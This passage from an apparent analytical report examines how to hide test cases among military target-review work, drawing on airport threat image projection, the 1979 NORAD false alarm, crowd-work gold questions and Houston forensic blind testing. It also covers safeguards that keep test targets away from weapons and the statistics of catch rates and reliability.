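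The percentage also depends on what testers count. Officers at an ordinary checkpoint look at every bag, but target reviewers see only what the software has picked out. Airports are beginning to face the same situation. ECAC (2026), a European civil aviation body, is drafting a concept paper on TIP for software that detects prohibited items automatically, and for "image on alarm" screening, in which officers look only at images that set off an alarm.

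### When tests appear

The simplest schedule is to decide at random, for each case, whether to inject a test. With a 3 percent chance each time, tests come 33 cases apart on average, but the gaps vary widely. After any test, there is a 26 percent chance that another follows within ten cases, and a 5 percent chance that none appears in the next hundred. A fixed interval would be easier for reviewers to predict.

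A random draw also puts most tests into the busiest hours, because most cases arrive then. This is inconvenient but useful, since testers need to know how reviewers perform under pressure. If they inject tests only in quiet hours, they learn the catch rate only for those hours.

Testers should begin with easy items. Schwaninger warned that difficult images could disrupt operations when an airport first introduces TIP. His group and the X-ray manufacturer Smiths Heimann built a system for Zurich airport that starts each officer on easy images and raises the difficulty as the officer improves.

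Scores from such a system are hard to compare because good officers get harder tests. Schwaninger's solution was a testing mode in which perhaps 30 to 50 percent of the test images are the same for every officer, shown in random order, and only those images count towards the score. Target review could use the same split, but the common items would have to stay secret until everyone had seen them.

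### When to reveal a test

Under the EU rules, an officer must get no hint that a test is coming or has appeared until a message reveals it. The software must also show a message when it fails to insert a test and the officer could see the failure. No message may cover the image of the bag, and each stays on the screen until the officer clears it. Target review needs a message for failed tests too. If the picture in a test file loads but its records do not, a message should immediately identify the case as a broken test, so that nobody spends an hour looking for the missing records.

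Immediate feedback helps people detect more, but Schwaninger described a side effect in 2009. Once officers learn that a suspicious bag contains no test item, they may assume that it is safe, even though whatever they saw is really in the bag.

The mistake is easy to make because the assumption is nearly always correct. Suppose one bag in a million holds a real bomb, and officers flag 80 percent of bombs and 5 percent of harmless bags. Once a message confirms that a flagged bag was not a test, the chance that it holds a bomb is about one in 60,000. An officer could work for decades without seeing the assumption fail. Airports therefore rely on the routine described earlier, in which staff check every flagged bag that holds no test item.

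The assumption would be wrong much more often in target review. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, the reviewer rejected 35 wrong nominations and about 47 sound ones. So when the software reports that a rejected nomination was not a test, the nomination still has about a 42 percent chance of being wrong. A reviewer might read "not a test" as "probably fine" and put the target back in the queue. To prevent this, the software should record the rejection before it shows the message, and only a second person should be able to reverse the rejection.

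Leaving out the "not a test" message would not hide which cases are real. If every test ends with a message, reviewers can tell that a case without one was real. A reviewer who approves a nomination and sees no message may also take that as confirmation, although it means only that nobody knows yet whether the decision was right.

Testers could remove both effects by revealing all results at the end of the shift. But the test cases would then stay in the system for hours, where other people could act on them, and reviewers would lose immediate feedback. The danger of a strike on a false target outweighs both effects, so tests in live target review should end as soon as the reviewer decides.

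### What the reviewer does next

At an airport, an officer who finds a projected weapon looks at the same bag again without it. A reviewer who finds an assembled nomination can go straight to the next one, because there is no real case to check.

If testers have planted an error in a live nomination, someone has to review the original version. A different reviewer should do this, because one who has found an error and learned that it was planted may be less inclined to look for another. The second review takes as much time as adding an assembled nomination to the queue, and it delays a decision on a real target. The delay may not matter for a warehouse, but a missile launcher can drive away, so testers should avoid planting errors in nominations of mobile targets.

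### What follows a miss

A single miss should lead to little more than an explanation. EU rules require the message about a missed image to appear with the image, so the officer sees what they overlooked. In target review, the software should also show the clue to the error, such as the newer photograph in which a wall separates the school from the naval base.

Repeated misses have consequences at airports. Officers must receive the results of their six-monthly evaluation, and airports must use those results to find weaknesses and adapt training. The authorities may also consider the results when they recertify officers, at least every three years. Buser and colleagues report that the EU requires extra training for officers whose TIP score falls below a threshold, though the published rules don't state the threshold.

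Since January 2026, recertification has required a theory test, an image interpretation test, and either an evaluation of performance on the job or a practical test. An authority can therefore recertify officers without using their TIP results. Officers who do not complete recertification in time, normally within three months, lose their permission to do the job.

Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their TIP scores. This seems unwise for target review, because reviewers can raise their catch rates by rejecting more nominations. If commanders also penalise reviewers for slowing the queue, the two pressures may roughly cancel out, but neither would make reviewers better at recognising errors.

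Reviewers can also be penalized because of chance variation in their scores. At a 5 percent test rate, a reviewer would see about 22 planted errors a month. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors in the long run would still score below 70 percent in about one month in eight. Misses should lead to training first. Only a low score over many months, considered together with the false alarm rate, should affect whether a reviewer keeps the job.

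### When a test looks real

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass attack on North America. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the cause was simulated data accidentally entering the live warning system. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern on the screens was unmistakably that of a full-scale Soviet strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

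The rest of the system worked as designed. NORAD's computers automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to an official report held by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. A phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD officials recognised the mistake within three minutes, but the warning had already gone out.

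NORAD never established exactly how the failure happened. Hartinger (1980), the general in command, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators had been unable to reproduce it in four months, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The remedy was a separate facility in Colorado Springs, where programmers could develop and test software away from the warning system.

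NORAD had two more false alarms in June 1980, both caused by a faulty component. Its fixes included changing the format of the routine messages it used to check its lines. In 1985 testimony, GAO put the total cost of the fixes, including a new 46-cent chip, at more than $16 million and said US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The events of 1979 are the strongest argument against live tests in target review. NORAD responded by taking simulated attacks off the live system, whereas live injection deliberately puts false targets on it. A good test item is also as convincing as the attack on NORAD's screens, because testers try to remove anything that could give it away. A compromise is to keep only the reviewer's screen live and make everything after it as separate from the live system as NORAD's test building in Colorado Springs.

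### When a real event looks like a test

People can also mistake a real event for a test. According to the 9/11 Commission's final report (2004), air traffic controllers in Boston phoned the north-eastern sector of US air defence at about 8:37 a.m. on 11 September 2001, nine minutes before a hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center. They reported that the aircraft had been hijacked and was heading for New York, and asked for fighters. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller replied that it was not an exercise or a test.

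The question was reasonable, because NORAD had scheduled a large exercise for that day, based on an imaginary bomber attack. The commission concluded that, if anything, the exercise had sped up the response because extra staff were on duty. NORAD's commander estimated that the switch to the real situation took about 30 seconds. So the confusion probably did little harm, partly because one short answer settled it.

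In target review, mistaking a real error for a test could do more harm than a 30-second delay. Suppose 5 percent of real nominations are wrong and testers plant errors in another 2.5 percent of cases. A reviewer who notices an error and assumes it is a test will be wrong about two times in three. The reviewer will still reject the nomination but may not report the faulty record behind it, so a school nominated by mistake could be nominated again a week later. An immediate message solves this if it also asks the reviewer to report the source of every real error.

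A more dangerous reviewer might approve a doubtful nomination, believing the software will stop it if it's a test. Testers can't remove that temptation completely, but they can tell reviewers that the software stops only test cases and that well over nine in ten of the cases they approve are real.

### Keeping test nominations away from weapons

The most important safeguard is a barrier between the reviewer's decision and the software that assigns weapons. It is safer for that software to accept only nominations with a digital signature from the operational database than to block anything labeled as a test. Test items never get a signature, and any case that loses its data is blocked. If the software relied on labels, a test that lost its label while moving between systems would be treated as an ordinary approved target.

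The drawback is that faults now block real targets. If the signature fails on one nomination in 1,000, a cell that reviews 200 a day will have a genuine nomination held up about every five days until someone checks it by hand. That is much better than a fault that lets a test target through, but a commander under attack may disagree, and any override for real targets would also let test targets through.

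Trials alone can't prove that the barrier is good enough. Suppose testers deliberately approve 1,000 test nominations and none gets through. That shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. At a 5 percent injection rate, reviewers approve about 6.6 test items a day, or about 2,400 a year. These are most of the sound items and the wrong ones that reviewers miss. Even after a perfect trial, about seven of them a year could still get through.

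On a live system, a test item that shows a valid target is as dangerous as one that shows a wrong target. The picture may show a real launcher, but if it is months old, the launcher has gone and a family may have parked there since. Testers therefore need a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. The EU's rules for explosive-detection dogs offer a model. Since 2026, handlers have had to train the dogs on items that have already been screened and secured. Testers could likewise build every item around a place on a separate no-strike list. The list would stop any test that got past the first barrier, but testers would have fewer places to choose from and would have to hide the list's usual warnings from the reviewer.

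The next safeguard is to withdraw test cases automatically. As soon as the reviewer decides, or a set time passes without a decision, the software should remove the case from the queue, shared maps and any other system that holds a copy. Until then, only the reviewer should be able to see it. Otherwise a colleague might notice the fake launcher on the map and send a drone to look at it. A request from the reviewer for fresh imagery could also send a drone, so it should end the test and reveal it. This loses some measurements of careful reviewers who ask for more evidence, so testers should record the request as a separate result instead of a miss.

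The test target is withdrawn after the first reviewer's decision, so the next approver never sees it. Testing whether that approver checks independently requires a separate trial with the weapons software disconnected.

Someone outside the chain of approval should keep a log of every test, with its location and its start and end times. Anyone unsure whether a target is real can then get an answer in seconds, as the air defence officer did in 2001. Investigators can also separate tests from real decisions after a strike, and engineers can keep false nominations out of the data used to train the targeting software. Covering the post day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. An existing duty officer could do it, but only one whose own performance isn't judged by the reviewers' scores.

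Under airport rules, a named administrator manages the TIP system's configuration, only authorised people may change its settings, and the system stores each officer's results for at least 12 months. Since 2026, any institute that certifies officers for the authorities must be fully independent of the companies that employ them. That requirement doesn't cover evaluations of performance on the job, so employers can still assess their own staff. Military target review should not copy this exception, because a commander whose cell scores badly has a reason to change the log.

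Finally, the duty officer should be able to suspend all tests with one command that also withdraws any still open. The officer might do this because of a fault in the barrier, friendly troops under fire, or a queue so long that each extra case delays an urgent one. Testers should decide in advance how long the queue must be to justify a suspension, because any day can look like an emergency during a war. If the officer suspends tests too readily, the catch rate will omit the hours when reviewers are most likely to approve a school as a target.

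Reviewers should know when tests are off. Some may relax if they think nobody is measuring them, but in an emergency it's more important that nobody has to ask whether a target is real.

### Live tests or separate sessions

A cell could avoid all of these dangers by testing reviewers in separate sessions, on a computer with no connection to any weapon. The EU accepts either separate sessions or TIP as the regular training that X-ray officers must have. Separate sessions count if officers spend at least six hours every six months on image training and tests, with a library of at least 1,000 images of 250 threat articles. TIP counts if its library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 articles and the officer spends at least a third of their working hours on that equipment. An airport with libraries of about 1,000 images each, like the one Buser and colleagues studied, has to hold the separate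 sessions as well.

Separate sessions are better for teaching. Schwaninger argued that TIP shows officers too few threats to be a powerful training tool. In his study, 72 people trained on hold-baggage images for an average of 28 sessions of 20 minutes over six months. Their d′ on bombs they had not seen in training rose by 71 percent, and the time they took to spot a bomb fell from about 5 seconds to 3.5. All 72 received the training, so part of the gain may come from getting used to the tests. Schwaninger's group had also developed the software. Still, even half that gain would be worth nine hours of practice.

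Test sessions measure the catch rate less accurately than live injection. Reviewers know they are being watched, and testers usually have to make errors common to fit enough of them in, which raises the catch rate, as in the mammogram experiment described earlier. A session with errors as rare as in real work would take far too long. At a 5 percent error rate, a reviewer would have to check 400 nominations to see 20 errors, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. Live injection adds only the time spent on the test items, because the reviewer's normal work supplies the rest.

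So a military that wants to improve its reviewers should start with sessions outside live operations, which cost little and can't kill anyone. It should add live tests only if it needs to know how many errors reviewers catch in real work, and only after engineers outside the targeting cell have tried and failed to get a false target through the barrier between reviewers and weapons. A unit should not run live tests if its reviewers and weapons software share a single system with no point at which an approved target can be held.

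## Whether reviewers learn to spot the tests

A set of test items that passes a sorting test before launch can still become easy to recognise later, because reviewers see items more than once, talk to each other and notice how tests arrive. Recognition means noticing that a case is a test, whether or not the reviewer judges its content correctly. A reviewer who rejects a nomination because it is "that launcher again" raises the catch rate without finding an error.

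Reviewers recognise tests in three ways. They notice a visible flaw, such as a shadow that points the wrong way. They have seen the item before or heard about it from a colleague. Or the context reveals the test, for example if tests tend to arrive just after a shift starts, or if the file lacks a record that every real nomination has. Better image editing helps with visible flaws but not with the other two.

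### What airport officers notice

The ethnographer Bassetti (2021) describes in *The tacit dimension of expertise* how screeners ask each other for help almost without words. One of them highlights something on the screen, and a colleague understands and comes over. Tests are hard to keep secret among people who work like this.

During her fieldwork at an Italian airport in 2013 and 2014, guards used all three routes. They spotted some test images by a slight difference in brightness along the edge of the threat, which showed up on only some monitors. They also remembered individual images and noticed objects that did not suit the bag or the passenger who seemed to own it.

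A guard could remember an image without knowing what it showed. One caught a test image of three round objects, and a colleague recognised it at once as "the three balls". When Bassetti asked what the balls were, the guard guessed that they might be bombs. Her colleague said only that the image had once fooled him too. Both would probably press the button if they saw the image again, even though they had learned little about bombs.

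Guards also showed new test images to whoever was nearby, and a guard who spotted one on a colleague's monitor could tip the colleague off. A guard could therefore recognise an image the first time it appeared on their own screen.

Riz à Porta and colleagues doubt that visible flaws in the test images explain much of the officers' scores. At the airport they studied, about one test image in six had a threat at an odd angle. Officers who relied on that flaw alone would have caught about 17 percent of the threats. These officers caught 88 percent, so they must have found most of them in some other way, presumably by searching.

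That argument is sound for visible flaws but doesn't cover repetition or context. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, an officer who inspected 200 bags on each of 200 days would see about 1,160 test images a year. If they all came from one library of about 250 objects, each object would appear four or five times. Learning what a type of bomb looks like is useful, but remembering a particular picture won't help officers find a real bomb, and the catch rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

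Officers also learn to spot covert tests that use real objects. The TSA says that when officers "begin to consistently discover covert testing methods", the testers start again with harder ones. The agency presents this as a strength because real attackers also change their methods, but it gives no figures for how long a method works before officers recognise it. Officers may recognise the tests in one programme sooner because local testers use inert bombs from kits kept at every checkpoint, and officers use the same kits to learn about bombs and their parts.

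Reviewers can also score highly without recognizing the test images or being good at finding threats. In autumn 2013 the Italian guards' employer began to punish anyone whose monthly catch rate fell below 80 percent, with warning letters and unpaid extra hours or pay cuts. At about the same time, the X-ray supplier introduced a library full of ordinary objects, such as nail files and small containers of liquid. Guards responded by pressing the button for nearly every bag and tray.

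They did this partly to avoid the penalties and partly for fear that looking for fake toiletries would distract them from real weapons. "But then you forget the knife!" one of them said. They reported the penalties to the labour inspectorate and the company dropped them, but the button-pressing continued. Only the rate of needless alarms would reveal this habit, which is another reason to include sound nominations in a test set for target review.

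### Hidden questions in crowd work

Companies pay many people online to label texts and pictures, and check their work with hidden questions whose answers the companies already know. Workers who get too many of these wrong lose the job. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed how workers could identify the hidden questions without finding any flaw in them.

Their method relies on counting. A company might want three answers to each ordinary question, so only three workers see it. Hidden questions are expensive to write, so the company has fewer of them and shows each one to many workers. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that works as follows:

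1. The plug-in turns each question on the worker's screen into a short code. Similar questions get similar codes, so small changes of wording don't hide a repeat.
2. It sends the code to a server that all the cooperating workers share.
3. The server counts how often each question has appeared.
4. Once the counts fall into two groups, the plug-in marks the questions in the higher group as probable tests.

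Checco and colleagues tried this on the records of two real jobs in which workers had sorted political sentences. They assumed that all workers used the plug-in, answered only the marked questions and guessed on any test it had failed to mark. In the larger job, which had 230 workers, they could have skipped about half of the questions. In some versions of the other job, they could have skipped eight in ten. In every case, their average accuracy on the tests stayed above 70 percent, the platform's cutoff for rejecting workers.

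This was a simulation, so it shows what workers could do without being caught, not what they actually do. The time saved also depends on how many workers cooperate. If only a tenth of them had used the plug-in, they would have saved almost no time.

In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) examined how people behave when they know which questions are tests. They had 244 workers decide whether customer reviews of clothes and shoes mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them a test. One group had no plug-in to mark the tests, another saw a mark on every test, and a third saw marks on only two thirds of the tests, half of them with low confidence.

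Workers with reliable marks spent longer on the tests but did not neglect the ordinary questions. They got 89 percent of the ordinary questions right, against 66 percent in the group without a plug-in. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have relieved some stress. The size of the gain in accuracy is doubtful, because workers in a pilot run got about 90 percent of the ordinary questions right without any help, so the comparison group may have been weak. Workers with unreliable marks behaved much like those with none.

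The participants also knew that the employer had supplied the plug-in, which may have made them more careful than people who cheat in secret. Still, the trial is some evidence that recognising tests doesn't necessarily make people careless about everything else, although their test scores would be misleading.

Later papers report the same weakness. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that small pools of hidden questions cause trouble when workers see them repeatedly and flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which deals with people who judge text for language models, still lists collusion as a weakness.

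Reviewers in a targeting cell wouldn't need a plug-in, since five people who share a room can tell each other what they have seen. But repetition would be a weaker clue for them than for crowd workers, because the software may nominate the same real building several times, so a familiar place isn't necessarily a test.

### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has mixed mock cases into its analysts' work since 2015. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are mock. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that the laboratory prepares the mock evidence itself and aims for a number of mock cases equal to 5 percent of each section's output in the previous year.

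Much of the effort to disguise tests goes into making them arrive like real work. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), test material enters the workflow in the same way as real evidence. Case managers handle communication between the analysts and whoever requests the work, which keeps an analyst from contacting the requester and discovering that the case is invented. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls this arrangement a precondition for blind tests.

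*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that from 2015 to 2018 the laboratory submitted 973 mock samples and completed 901. Analysts recognized 51 of them as tests, about 6 percent of those completed. That is probably a minimum, since the count would leave out any sample that an analyst suspected but did not report.

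Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that the laboratory gave a gift card to an analyst who identified a mock case, while one who mistook a real case for a test paid the director a dollar. One firearms examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. The quality team has struggled to make bullets that look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall, and it rarely uses guns from the laboratory's own collection because examiners may recognise them.

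The latest analysis, published in 2025 by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, the laboratory's director and others, examined how recognising a test affects examiners' answers. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases and report a match, a non-match or "inconclusive". Three of 11 examiners had worked out which samples were mock. When examiners realised a sample was a test, they were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive".

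That result is under dispute. Undark reports that the journal is investigating concerns about the paper, and the psychologist Max Guyll says several problems prevent firm conclusions from the data. The laboratory's director also points out that the group was small and may not represent the roughly 900 examiners in the country. The direction of the result is still plausible. In a survey, examiners estimated that about 20 percent of their answers in routine casework were inconclusive, while in studies that examiners knew to be tests, the share exceeded 50 percent.

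The result matters for target review because it is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that someone who recognises a test will score a hit, as an airport officer does by pressing the button. A firearms examiner who recognises a test may instead avoid giving an answer, since "inconclusive" can't be wrong. A target reviewer might do either, by rejecting the nomination or by sending it back for more evidence.

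### Correcting the catch rate

Recognised tests inflate the catch rate, as in the sorting-test example, so testers have to work back from the observed rate to the true one. If reviewers recognise a share s of the tests and always flag them, testers remove those tests from both the catches and the total:

true rate = (observed rate − s) ÷ (1 − s)

If reviewers reject 540 of 600 wrong nominations injected as tests, their observed catch rate is 90 percent. If they recognised one sixth of the tests, they could reject those 100 without finding the error. They caught 440 of the other 500, so their true rate is 88 percent. If they recognised half, they caught 240 of the other 300, and their true rate is 80 percent.

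Corrected catch rates, by the share of tests recognised:

| Observed rate | 6% recognised | One sixth recognised | Half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% | 60% |
| 70% | 68% | 64% | 40% |

The 6 percent column uses the share of mock samples that Houston's analysts recognised as mock. The one-sixth figure would apply if airport officers recognised every image with a threat at an odd angle as a test. No study has found that reviewers recognise half of the tests, but they plausibly could if the library were small and everyone had seen it several times.

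The correction, in percentage points, grows as the observed score falls. When reviewers recognise half the tests, the true miss rate is twice the observed one, so an observed rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 20 percent, and 30 percent means 60 percent.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Reviewers flag every test they recognise.** If they flag only 95 percent of them, the true rate in the example with half recognised is 85 percent instead of 80. If they send recognised tests back for more evidence, and testers count that as a miss, the true rate could even be higher than the observed one.
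- **The recognised tests are as hard as the others.** At airports, flaws are more common in simple bags, where officers would have found many of the threats anyway. The formula then corrects too much.
- **The share s is right for the person whose score testers are correcting.** A reviewer who recognises half the tests and one who recognises none can both score 90 percent. A group average for s would make the first look better than they are and the second look worse.

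Testers who don't know s should calculate the true rate for a low and a high guess and report the range. An observed rate of 80 percent, for example, might give a range of 60 to 79 percent. With a range that wide, testers need to find out more about how often reviewers recognize the tests before they judge anyone by the score.

### Signs that reviewers recognise tests

The most useful sign that reviewers have learned to spot the tests is that they do better on old items than on new ones. Testers can measure this by randomly splitting a set of items before launch, using one half immediately and holding back the other for six months. The halves should be equally hard, so any later difference in performance probably comes from reviewers' exposure to the first half.

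Suppose reviewers then reject 90 percent of the wrong nominations in the old half and 80 percent in the new half. If they recognise none of the new items, 80 percent is the true rate, and the same formula gives the share of old items they recognise:

(90 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80) = 50 percent

The gap can also come from real learning. Reviewers who have seen the same inflatable launcher five times may have become better at spotting inflatable launchers. Testers can check by showing them a new photograph of that launcher in a different place. Reviewers who learned what the launcher looks like should still catch it, while those who remembered the picture should do no better than on any new item. Rising airport scores, including those at one airport over four years, could likewise reflect either learning or memory of the test images.

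Unusually fast answers are another, less reliable sign. A reviewer who rejects the school in ten seconds, without opening the newer photograph that shows the playground, has probably recognised the test. But in the 2020 trial, workers spent more time on the questions they knew to be tests. Checco and colleagues also warn that penalising speed penalises honest people who are quick. A better method is to compare each reviewer's time on tests with their time on similar real cases and look for a difference in either direction. The log of which documents the reviewer opened is even more informative.

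Testers can also have the software ask the reviewer whether a case seemed artificial, after it records the decision and before it reveals a test. It has to ask this about some real cases too. If reviewers say yes to 30 percent of the tests and 10 percent of the real cases, the method from the sorting test estimates that they recognised about 22 percent of the tests.

Houston's gift cards would be a poor model for target review. A reward for finding tests gives reviewers a reason to search for editing flaws instead of errors. It also encourages them to think that a doubtful nomination might be only a test.

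### Countermeasures and their costs

| Measure | Route it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retire each item after a reviewer has seen it once | Repetition | More than 500 new items a year |
| Make new variants of old items | Repetition | Less work per item, but each variant needs a new difficulty check |
| Keep the test rate secret and vary it | Context | Some months with too few tests to score anyone |
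| Use real past errors | Visible flaws | Limited supply, and reviewers may remember the cases |
| Submit tests through the normal channels | Context | Staff to stand between testers and reviewers |

Retiring items takes the most work. Each reviewer in the five-person cell described earlier needs more than 500 items a year. If all five see the same items, that number is enough for the whole cell, but the reviewers can warn each other about them. If each item goes to only one reviewer, the cell needs about 2,600 a year. At two hours to build and check each item, that is about 5,200 hours, or three full-time jobs instead of less than one. Reviewers who never see the same items are also harder to compare.

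Results from crowd work are similar. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of hidden questions from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the cost of a job. They also simulated a cheaper method, always picking the hidden question that workers had seen least often, but it made almost no difference. They were more hopeful about keeping the same workers longer, because a few people who each do a lot of work produce fewer repeats than many people who each do a little. A military could apply this by not rotating reviewers in and out of a cell every few weeks.

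A compromise would be to retire only the items that reviewers are most likely to remember. A school beside a naval base is easy to describe to a colleague, while one truck among trees looks much like another. The truck items are also the easiest to vary, because testers can use a different photograph or a different wrong label. To vary a memorable item, testers have to change the place, not just the date or the file number.

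Keeping the test rate secret achieves little by itself. If a message follows every test, a reviewer can count the messages and work out the rate within a few weeks. Houston's 5 percent target is public, and its analysts still reported noticing few of the mock samples. Unpredictable timing matters more than keeping the average rate secret. Testers could vary the rate between 2 and 8 percent from week to week, although periods with a low rate would produce less data.

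Tests made from real past errors avoid the visible flaws of edited pictures. But a military can only reuse the errors it has found, and these may be easier to catch than the ones it never noticed. Famous cases such as Minab are useless because every reviewer has heard of them. Analysts who handled a case should not be tested on it, so in a small unit a good example may be usable on only one or two people.

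Contextual clues are the hardest to remove, because the safety measures create some of them. A test nomination must stay off the shared map, so a reviewer who asks a colleague whether the launcher appears there will discover the test. The Houston forensic laboratory faced a milder version of this problem. Forensic Resources' *Houston in the Blind* reports that one of the laboratory's main difficulties was deciding whether mock samples could go through the databases that analysts search for fingerprints, ballistic marks and DNA.

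Testers in target review should accept these clues, because a test that spreads to other systems could lead to a strike, which is worse than a spoiled measurement. They can still limit the damage to the score. A request for fresh imagery ends a test and reveals it, so reviewers may start making requests to find out which cases are real. On a real nomination, the request brings real evidence, so the habit does little harm beyond the delay and the use of a drone. But if requests rise sharply after the programme starts, the tests that run to the end will mostly be ones that raised no suspicion, and the measured catch rate will be lower than the true one.

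## Calculating the catch rate and how many tests it takes

If testers plant 100 wrong nominations in a reviewer's work over several months and the reviewer rejects 85, the catch rate is 85 percent. Anyone using that rate to decide whether to retrain the reviewer, or to tell a commander how many errors get through, also needs to know how much chance could have affected it and whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

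### How precise 85 out of 100 is

A reviewer who catches 85 percent of errors in the long run won't catch exactly 85 in every 100. Statisticians express the resulting uncertainty with a 95 percent interval, a range that contains the true long-run rate in about 95 cases out of 100. For 85 catches in 100 tests, the interval runs from about 77 to 91 percent.

The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation:

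√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 0.036, or 3.6 points

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 78 to 92 percent. This shortcut works badly for very high scores, where the range can extend past 100 percent. Wilson's formula corrects for that and gives 77 to 91 percent.

In the five-person cell described earlier, a 5 percent test rate gives each reviewer about one planted error per working day. At that pace, a catch rate of 85 percent becomes more precise like this:

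| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64–95% | 4 weeks |
| 40 | 34 | 71–93% | 8 weeks |
| 100 | 85 | 77–91% | 20 weeks |
| 200 | 170 | 79–89% | 40 weeks |
| 400 | 340 | 81–88% | 80 weeks |

A reviewer who worked every day would need more than three months to reach 100 tests, and one who took weekends off would need nearly five. Halving the width of the interval after that takes four times as many tests. A long collection period also hides change. A reviewer who caught 75 percent in the first ten weeks and 95 percent in the next ten would have the same overall catch rate, 85 percent, as one who caught 85 percent throughout.

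The interval accounts only for chance, so if the test items are too easy, or reviewers recognise some of them, running more tests will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The formula also treats each test as independent. Five misses by a reviewer during one exhausted night shift provide less information than five misses on five ordinary days, but the formula counts them the same.

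### Whether a score separates one reviewer from another

Suppose one reviewer catches 85 of 100 planted errors and a colleague catches 75. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the two might be equally good. Testers would need about 250 planted errors for each reviewer, roughly a year's worth of tests, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. Rankings of several reviewers are even less reliable. If five reviewers all had a true catch rate of 85 percent and took 100 tests each, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 8 points on average.

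Reliability describes this problem for a whole group. It is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 5.5 points and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the two variances are about 30 and 13. The reliability is then 30 ÷ (30 + 13), or about 0.7, and chance accounts for the other 30 percent of the variation in measured catch rates.

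Nobody can observe true rates, so researchers estimate reliability by splitting each person's tests in half and checking whether people who do well on one half also do well on the other. The correlation between the halves is too low, because each half has only half the tests. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that, and also predicts what would happen with any other number of tests:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

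Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82, and 400 give 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or 0.90.

The formula assumes that all the tests measure the same thing, which is doubtful at an airport, where every projected pistol appears in a different bag. Buser and colleagues checked the formula on TIP records of 1,199,838 tests of 728 cabin-baggage officers between July 2015 and June 2019. They paired each officer's consecutive tests, split every pair at random and correlated the officers' catch rates on the two halves. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. For up to 100 tests per officer, the formula's predictions closely matched what they measured in all eight half-years.

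Number of tests per officer needed to reach each level of reliability:

| Half-year | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 |

Officers saw an average of 345 tests per half-year. Just under half of them saw enough tests for a reliability of 0.9 in the first half-year, and none did in the eighth.

The reliability a score needs depends on how testers use it. Following testing textbooks, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Based on the airport's figures, a target reviewer who sees one planted error per working day would need seven to fifteen months to get a score with a reliability of 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take almost three years based on the figures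 for the eighth half-year, and many reviewers would have moved to another post by then.

These numbers don't transfer directly, because reliability depends on how much people differ. If the true catch rates of target reviewers had a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 tests would give a reliability of nearly 0.9. A single five-person cell can't estimate its own reliability, because a correlation calculated from so few people is mostly noise. It should therefore rely on each reviewer's interval and leave reliability to a study of many cells.

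### Why better scores were harder to tell apart

The airport's officers needed twice as many tests in the eighth half-year as in the first because their scores had risen. The average catch rate was below 90 percent in the first five half-years and rose over the whole period. As more officers approached 100 percent, their scores could differ less.

A high average also reduces the chance error, so the effect on reliability isn't obvious. Suppose a group's average rises from 85 to 93 percent. With 100 tests per reviewer, the standard error falls from 3.6 to about 2.6 points. But if the standard deviation of the true rates also falls, from 5.5 points to 3, reliability drops from 0.7 to about 0.58. Buser and colleagues found that both the error and the true differences shrank, and that the true differences shrank more.

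Low reliability of this kind can be a good sign. If every reviewer catches 97 percent of realistic, difficult test items, a commander has no need to rank the reviewers. But it is a problem if scores rose because reviewers had seen the tests before and found them easier.

Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had improved through experience or training, the airport had selected better recruits, or officers had become familiar with the stored images. The comparison of old and held-back items described earlier would have separated skill from familiarity, but an airport has to set that up in advance.

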